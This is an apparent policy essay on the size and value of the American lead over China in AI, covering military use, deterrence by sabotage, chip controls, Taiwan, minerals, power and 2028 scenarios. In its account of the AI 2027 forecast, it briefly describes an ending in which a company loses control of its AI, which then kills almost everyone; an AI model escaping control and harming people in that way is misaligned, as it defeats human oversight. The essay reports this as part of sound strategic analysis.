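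China's armed forces face similar obstacles. Anthropic points out that they are buying DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support hacking, but these purchases don't show how well the models work in combat. A 2026 Center for a New American Security study, translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) ("American hawks' report makes a rare admission of 'defeat on two fronts'"), found that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and planning, but that energy use and slow responses had kept the military from deploying them widely.

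Kimi K3, for example, needs more hardware than a small drone can carry or power. Its weights alone would fill the memory of about 18 H100s, which draw roughly 25 kilowatts with their servers and cooling. The drone would need either a connection to a data centre, which an enemy could jam, or a much smaller model, which engineers would have to train and test. China also has little combat data of its own for such tests, because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

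The speed of adoption determines how much of a lead in models reaches the battlefield. If the leader takes A months to field a new capability and the follower takes B, the lead in the field is

L + B − A

Suppose the United States is six months ahead in models but needs 24 months to put one into a weapon, while China needs 18. Both would field the weapon at the same time. With a 24-month lead in models, the United States would still be 18 months ahead. In hacking, where both delays may be only a few weeks, almost the whole lead in models carries over, but so do the follower's gains as it catches up.

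Anthropic's claim therefore fits cyber operations much better than weapons, where six months is too short to guarantee any advantage. RAND (2026) likewise treats the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the race to gain military power from AI as separate.

### Does a lead deter or provoke?

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage in AI to deter aggression. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI would defeat an invasion of Taiwan, they would have less reason to attempt one. But if they expected the American advantage to keep growing until China could no longer defend itself, they might act before that happened.

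A RAND study discussed in the newsletter Import AI found that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe advanced AI will be powerful enough to give a rival decisive advantages. The danger depends on this belief, even if it is wrong. A government that publicly promises a durable and growing lead may therefore frighten its rival more than the technology itself does.

When the two sides are nearly equal, each has a good chance of winning and less reason to attack the other's laboratories, but an accident or a false report of a breakthrough could still cause panic. A 24-month lead gives the follower more to fear and less hope of catching up peacefully, but it also gives the leader time to prepare for an attack. Whether deterrence works may depend more on how quickly the lead changes and what the leader promises not to do with it than on its size.

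### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. It would sabotage the project first. Because each side expects this, neither should make an open bid for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threatened response can escalate in steps:

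- covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run
- open cyberattacks on a project
- physical attacks on its data centres
- wider attacks on things unrelated to AI

Nuclear programmes provide precedents. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. The United States did not attack China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, and North Korea has nuclear weapons despite the sabotage. These cases are better evidence that powerful states consider sabotage than that it works.

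The most detailed critique is *Refining MAIM* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It starts from the principle that deterrence needs a clear line that the other side can see being crossed. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as that line. But AI takes over research gradually, so it may never be obvious when a lab crosses the line, and by the time a rival is sure, it may have little time left to respond. A government could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but it would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also describes how hard it is to see how far a rival has got.

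MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and AI chips are spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably destroyed only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects but didn't stop them. A state that expects to dominate the world if it wins, or to be defeated if it doesn't, might accept such delays and continue.

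Delay matters more when the lead is small. If China could set American labs back by six months without suffering a similar delay, it would erase K3's lag but only a quarter of a 24-month American lead. China would have to do far more damage to erase a large lead, probably with attacks it couldn't hide. American labs could also use their better models to strengthen their cyber defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. Better cyber defence, one of the main benefits Anthropic expects from a lead, could therefore make a crisis more violent.

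Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to channel that temptation into a stable arrangement. MIRI accepts that states won't remain idle but wants the line drawn much earlier, for instance at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count buildings and chips more easily than they can judge how much of a lab's research is done by its AI. An earlier line would also slow progress on useful AI.

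Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to put avoiding disaster before winning the race. They propose that it make its AI systems harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's new weapons. Many of these measures would be useful whether the American lead was five months or two years.

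### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has had a much larger military lead before. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, 49 months before the Soviet Union did in August 1949. During that time Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, helped communists take power in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have deterred more aggressive acts, such as an attack on the aircraft supplying Berlin. But Washington still couldn't dictate the rules for nuclear technology or the future of Eastern Europe.

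One reason is that the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. Another is that destroying Soviet cities was too extreme a response to most disputes, and the Soviet army could have retaliated in Western Europe. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to impose international control while the monopoly lasted, but American leaders never issued such an ultimatum.

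American officials also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, even though they knew exactly when their own country had built one. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the next month, almost four years before that date, partly because its spies had obtained the American design.

The comparison between the nuclear monopoly and a lead in AI fails in several ways, some of which favour Anthropic. A government can use AI every day for espionage, research and economic growth without taking a step as drastic as dropping a bomb. Unlike a bomb, AI can also help build its successor. A lead in AI might therefore bring more influence per month than the nuclear monopoly did.

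Other differences make an AI lead less valuable. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs until 1949, while China would still have very capable models if it were 12 or 24 months behind. American companies also sell access to their AI around the world. And someone who steals model weights doesn't have to build a plutonium factory to use them, as someone who steals a bomb design does.

China has more than 600 nuclear warheads. However far ahead American AI is, Washington can't threaten China's survival without risking American cities, unless AI lets it find and disable those weapons or stop them in flight. A lead that brought the United States close to that ability would give it far more leverage than a lead in hacking or planning, but would also give Beijing its strongest reason to attack before the ability was ready.

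## The 2028 scenarios compared by lead size

In Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks America could win with a lead of three to six months. Its 2025 essay *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China stays that far behind through 2028, even though it steals American research secrets and finished models.

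### Other projections

The AI Futures Project derived this lead from each side's share of the world's compute. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%, and it expected little change through 2027. The five-to-one advantage in chips gives the United States a lead of only a few months because American companies divide their chips among themselves, while in the scenario China pools two thirds of its chips in one national project.

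In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a lead of a few months matters a lot because AI takes over AI research in 2027 and 2028, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. The scenario's two endings branch from the same point, with the same American lead. In the "race" ending, the leading American company presses on and loses control of its AI, which later kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes time to make its AI trustworthy and still stays ahead of China.

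*Why America Wins* also partly supports the idea of a lock-in. The AI Futures Project expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if export controls were weakly enforced. It expected a strong lead to last until 2035 or longer if they were strictly enforced. Washington would have to keep up that strict enforcement for at least eight years.

The essay rejects the idea that China's larger supply of researchers could make up for its missing chips. In the group's model, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would compete for the same compute. But if the same relationship held for small increases, having two to four times as many researchers as the United States would speed up China's progress by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, about as much as METR's estimates of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.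 The essay's better argument is that American labs recruit from the whole world, so China may have no advantage in researchers.

*AI Global Scenario-Planning*, by Sam Brannen of OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, gives no lead in months. It builds four futures for the following two years from two drivers, compute capacity and the adoption of AI:

- **America's AI Century:** the United States removes its infrastructure bottlenecks, builds far more compute and takes a commanding lead in models and adoption.
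- **Global AI with Chinese Characteristics:** looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown make China the leader in chips, models and adoption.
- **The US Standard:** China builds up its compute, but its models lag. American companies dominate adoption through trust, innovation and alliances, although construction at home has slowed.
- **China's AI+ World:** the United States keeps adding compute, but China wins more and more of the world's customers with cheap models that they can adapt.

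Anthropic's two scenarios resemble the first and last of these, but neither corresponds to the US Standard, in which America does well abroad without building quickly at home. Brannen suggests watching China's progress on compute, and each country's market share and domestic adoption. In 2026 these signs were mixed. Huawei made about 4% as much processing power as Nvidia, which fits America's AI Century, but Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter, which fits China's AI+ World.

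OpenAI has been vague about the size of the lead. In March 2025 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the Brunswick Social Value Review (2025) that America was between six months and three years ahead.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, disputes the idea that the United States could "lock in" an advantage through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier models. Rhodium, a research firm, divides AI technology into eight layers, from raw materials and energy through chips and models to networks, devices and applications. It uses market shares to score China and a bloc of the G7 countries and partners such as Taiwan and South Korea from 0 to 4 in each layer. It concludes that only China has a credible path to becoming highly self-sufficient across all eight layers, while American strengths depend on allies.

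Rhodium averages the scores of individual products, which can hide a low score on the product that matters most. A country could make nine of the ten products it needs for advanced chips and score well, but still make no advanced chips because it lacks the tenth, a lithography machine.

The report then works backwards from 2035, comparing a "winning" future with a "game over" one. Rhodium expects that in 2035, secure supplies of critical inputs and trust in connected devices will matter "far more than any snapshot of model performance". It thinks a secure future requires a coalition that can produce and buy at China's scale, and a collective threat that deters Beijing from withholding minerals. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) also want democracies to build AI infrastructure together, and they think there is only a short time in which to pull ahead.

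Rhodium doesn't estimate the lead in months either, but it predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos within months. The prediction was partly right, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks but not in general capability.

### The missing middle

Anthropic's 2028 scenarios include a US lead of "only a few months" and one of 12 to 24 months. Most estimates from autumn 2026 fall between the two. In October, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and said the United States had about seven times as much compute as China.

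Moderately successful controls would also leave the two countries in the middle range in 2028. In the earlier example in which Chinese compute doubles every year, the lead reaches about 11 months in January 2028.

Anthropic chose two extremes, as scenario writers often do, to show what is at stake in a policy decision. But using only extremes makes partial enforcement look like failure. A lead of nine or ten months would miss Anthropic's target but give developers more time to repair software than a four-month lead.

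### What changes with the size of the lead

The table sorts the likely effects by the size of the American lead, measured backward. E marks a cell based on an event or measurement from a time when the lead was about that size. C marks conjecture, including formulas, invented examples and historical analogies.

| American lead | Release of models | AI infrastructure abroad | Norms | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
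| China level or ahead | C: American companies face the most pressure to cut tests short | C: Chinese models win on quality as well as price, but China lacks chips for data centres abroad | C: Beijing can set conditions for access to the best models | C: Chinese hackers may get new capabilities first |
| Under 6 months | C: a 30-day review uses up at least a sixth of the lead | C: cheaper Chinese models are good enough for much office work | E: DeepSeek's designs spread among open developers | E: Chinese models catch up at attacking networks within months |
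| 6 to 12 months | E: Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but dropped its pledge to pause | E: Chinese models handle most tokens on OpenRouter, while closed, mostly American ones earn most of the money | E: Washington and Beijing agreed to hold regular talks | C: at least half of company servers get fixes in time |
| 12 to 24 months | E: American companies still rushed to compete with each other after ChatGPT | C: American models keep the hardest work and cheap ones the routine work | E: the Geneva talks brought no agreement | C: most company servers get fixes in time, but much hospital equipment doesn't |
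| Over 24 months | C: companies have time for a long pause if their American rivals pause too | C: Chinese models can't do the newest work, but customers fear dependence | C: the nuclear monopoly suggests limited influence | C: deterrence is strong, but so is the motive for a preventive attack |

Only seven of the 20 cells rest on evidence, and most of those rest on a single episode. The evidence for a lead of 12 to 24 months comes from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker and governments had less reason to fear them. There is no evidence for the top and bottom rows because the lead on Epoch's index has stayed between those extremes since 2023.

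Most effects change gradually as the lead grows, with no jump at 12 months. The lead's value for repairing company servers rises fastest between six and 12 months, a range that Anthropic's two scenarios leave out. In the earlier example, the share of servers still exposed falls from 50% with a six-month lead to 13% with a 12-month lead.

The motive for a preventive attack also depends on how suddenly the lead appears. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes an OpenAI paper in which an abrupt and decisive advantage leaves the weaker side to choose between striking while it still can and accepting permanent inferiority.

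### When transformative AI arrives

Anthropic assumes that transformative AI exists by 2028 in both of its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* covers a wider range, with five scenarios running from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. In an AI winter, the leaders' progress would stall and their followers could catch up, so even a 24-month lead might disappear within a few years.

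In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates gives late 2027, and extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's latest estimate, whether or not they match earlier ones. These results are not fully independent, because several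 of them rely on data from Anthropic.

The group's forecasts have also moved a great deal:

- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed the scenario predicted. They later raised this to about 75%.
- In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
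- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, hardly changed their forecast. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, which is what they later inferred from METR's report.

These forecasts shifted a lot in three months and could shift back. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and many people remain sceptical. The OpenAI paper that SLDinfo describes provides a rough check. It cites a model in which AI doubles the world's productivity within three years if artificial general intelligence needs only 2,500 times as much compute as the largest current training runs. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year from early 2026, it will reach that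 level in just over three years, in 2029.

Transformative AI could also come too soon for Anthropic's plan. If it arrives in July 2027, the new rule on rented chips will have been fully in force for only five months. If Chinese compute doubles every year, a lead of eight months in February would have grown to little more than nine by July. Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for such an AI, and perhaps its weights. If transformative AI comes in the 2030s, the AI Futures Project expects China to be in a strong position, because it may by then make large numbers of its own chips. A 12-to-24-month lead in 2028 is therefore most useful if the decisive advances come between about 2028 and 2030.

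### Taiwan's factories

The United States can restrict China's chip supply because TSMC makes the best chips and follows American export rules. But American companies depend on the same factories. TSMC has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a Chinese blockade or invasion could disrupt it. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, so a blockade could stop the factories without damaging them. One reader thought "all bets would be off" after an invasion and was surprised that *Why America Wins* left it out.

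Losing Taiwan's production would not erase the American lead immediately, because American companies would keep the chips they already had. If they started with nine times as much compute as China and got no new chips, while China's stock grew by half each year, the ratio would fall to six to one after a year and four to one after two. That growth rate is about what Huawei's expected 2026 output would add to the compute China owns. The lead could shrink more slowly, since American factories would continue to make some chips and a war would also disrupt China's imports of chipmaking materials.

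### Retaliation through minerals

China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, and produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Rhodium expects Beijing to use its control of these supplies to retaliate if Washington tightens its restrictions.

China has used minerals to weaken an American export control before, and it took about a month. In October 2025, Beijing announced broad licensing rules for rare earths, then suspended them after President Trump met Xi Jinping. In the same truce, Washington suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

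By 2028, retaliation would probably hurt robots, drones and electric cars more than language models, because those products need large quantities of magnets and batteries. Data centres need many of their supplies in smaller amounts, which are easier to stockpile. Retaliation could affect the American lead in models mainly through politics, if manufacturers short of magnets persuade Washington to relax the chip rules.

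### Power and money

OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* warns of an "electron gap" between China, which added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States, which added 51. OpenAI has an interest in making the gap look urgent because it is building data centres and wants government help to add 100 gigawatts a year. More than four fifths of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce their full output only part of the time.

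Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* puts China's total electricity use at about twice America's, although American data centres used more than Chinese ones in 2024 (184 to 231 terawatt-hours, against 140). China can use its spare electricity to run Huawei's less efficient chips, but not to replace the chips it lacks.

Power could limit how many new chips American companies can switch on. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to 23 million H100s, which would need about 32 gigawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Newer chips use less power for the same work, and some will go abroad, but the demand is still large compared with 51 gigawatts of new capacity. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that permits and regulations could prevent America from meeting that demand.

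The United States currently has a wide lead in spending. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in one year. Even half of that would be about 18 times Alibaba's planned annual spending.

But a financial crisis could stop the lead from growing. If investors became cautious and the number of American chips only doubled each year, like China's in the earlier example, both countries would advance at the same speed, even though America would still have many times as many chips.

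### Controls across elections

The better future Anthropic describes requires the chip controls to last past January 2029, when a new president takes office. That is far from certain, because the US government has changed its chip rules so often.

Even a modest yearly chance of a reversal adds up. If the chance of a serious loosening is 20% a year, the probability that the controls are still intact is 64% at the end of 2028 and 51% at the end of 2029.

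Legislation could make a reversal less likely. Besides the Remote Access Security Act, American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares a transactional approach to China with robust enforcement and describes a path between the two as more likely. If that is right, the most likely policy will produce neither of Anthropic's futures.

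### Using the lead well

Most recent proposals for using an American lead involve slowing down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on improving their models' capabilities, starting in January 2027. The rest would go to customers, safety research and other uses, and independent auditors would check the companies' reports. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to adopt a more lasting policy.

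A year is also longer than the whole American lead in 2026. Whether the United States would fall behind depends on how much China slows down too. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar means. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also expect Chinese labs to slow down if they have less to copy.

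Suppose that the lead is L months, American progress falls a year behind schedule, and China gets a share d of its progress from the United States. The remaining lead is then

L − 12(1 − d)

An eight-month US lead shrinks to two months if half of China's progress comes from America, disappears if the share is a third, and becomes a four-month Chinese lead if the share is zero. Nobody has measured this share directly.

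*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having nine times as much compute, which it would keep during a slowdown and could later use to run more AI researchers. Parrack also considers how this could fail: China might pool its chips while American companies couldn't, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) urges Washington to secure matching restraint from Beijing.

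A democratic government with far better AI than anyone else could also abuse its lead by spying on its own citizens. Surveillance was already an issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### How the conditions combine

Apart from the date of transformative AI, Anthropic's better future might depend on five conditions: Taiwan keeps supplying chips, China doesn't cut off vital minerals, American power and money keep up, the controls survive, and the United States uses its lead well. If the conditions are independent and each has a 70% chance, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 59%. Adding transformative AI by 2028 as a sixth, equally likely condition lowers these figures to 12% and 53%.

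These percentages are illustrations, not estimates, and the conditions are not independent. For any set of events, the chance that all of them happen is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₅ given A₁ to A₄)

so each probability after the first should assume that the earlier conditions have already come true. Depending on how the conditions are connected, the result can fall anywhere between the limits in the table.

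| Chance of each condition | Lowest possible chance of all five | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 17% | 70% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |

All five conditions are more likely to hold if they share a common cause. Suppose relations with China have a 60% chance of staying calm, and each condition has a 90% chance of holding if they do and a 40% chance if they don't. Each condition's overall chance is still 70%, but the chance that all five hold rises from 17% to 36%, because the failures tend to happen together. Early success in AI could have a similar effect by attracting money for data centres and shortening the time the controls have to last.

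Other connections between the conditions lower the chance that all five hold. Strict export controls give Beijing a reason to withhold minerals, as it did in 2025. Suppose mineral supplies have a 60% chance of staying open if the controls survive and a 93% chance if Washington relaxes them. The overall chance that supplies stay open is again 70%, but the chance that all five conditions hold falls to 14%.

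The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because some failures would shrink the lead without ending it. A year of power shortages might leave the United States 10 months ahead instead of 14. That would rule out Anthropic's better future as written but still allow most of the benefits in the table by lead size.

The worse of Anthropic's two futures also requires several things, including continued chip rentals and distillation. Some of these looked less likely by December 2026 than in May, because the rule on rented chips was in force and Anthropic had cut most of the distillation it could detect. Even if this future also had a 17% chance, there would be a 66% chance that neither happened.
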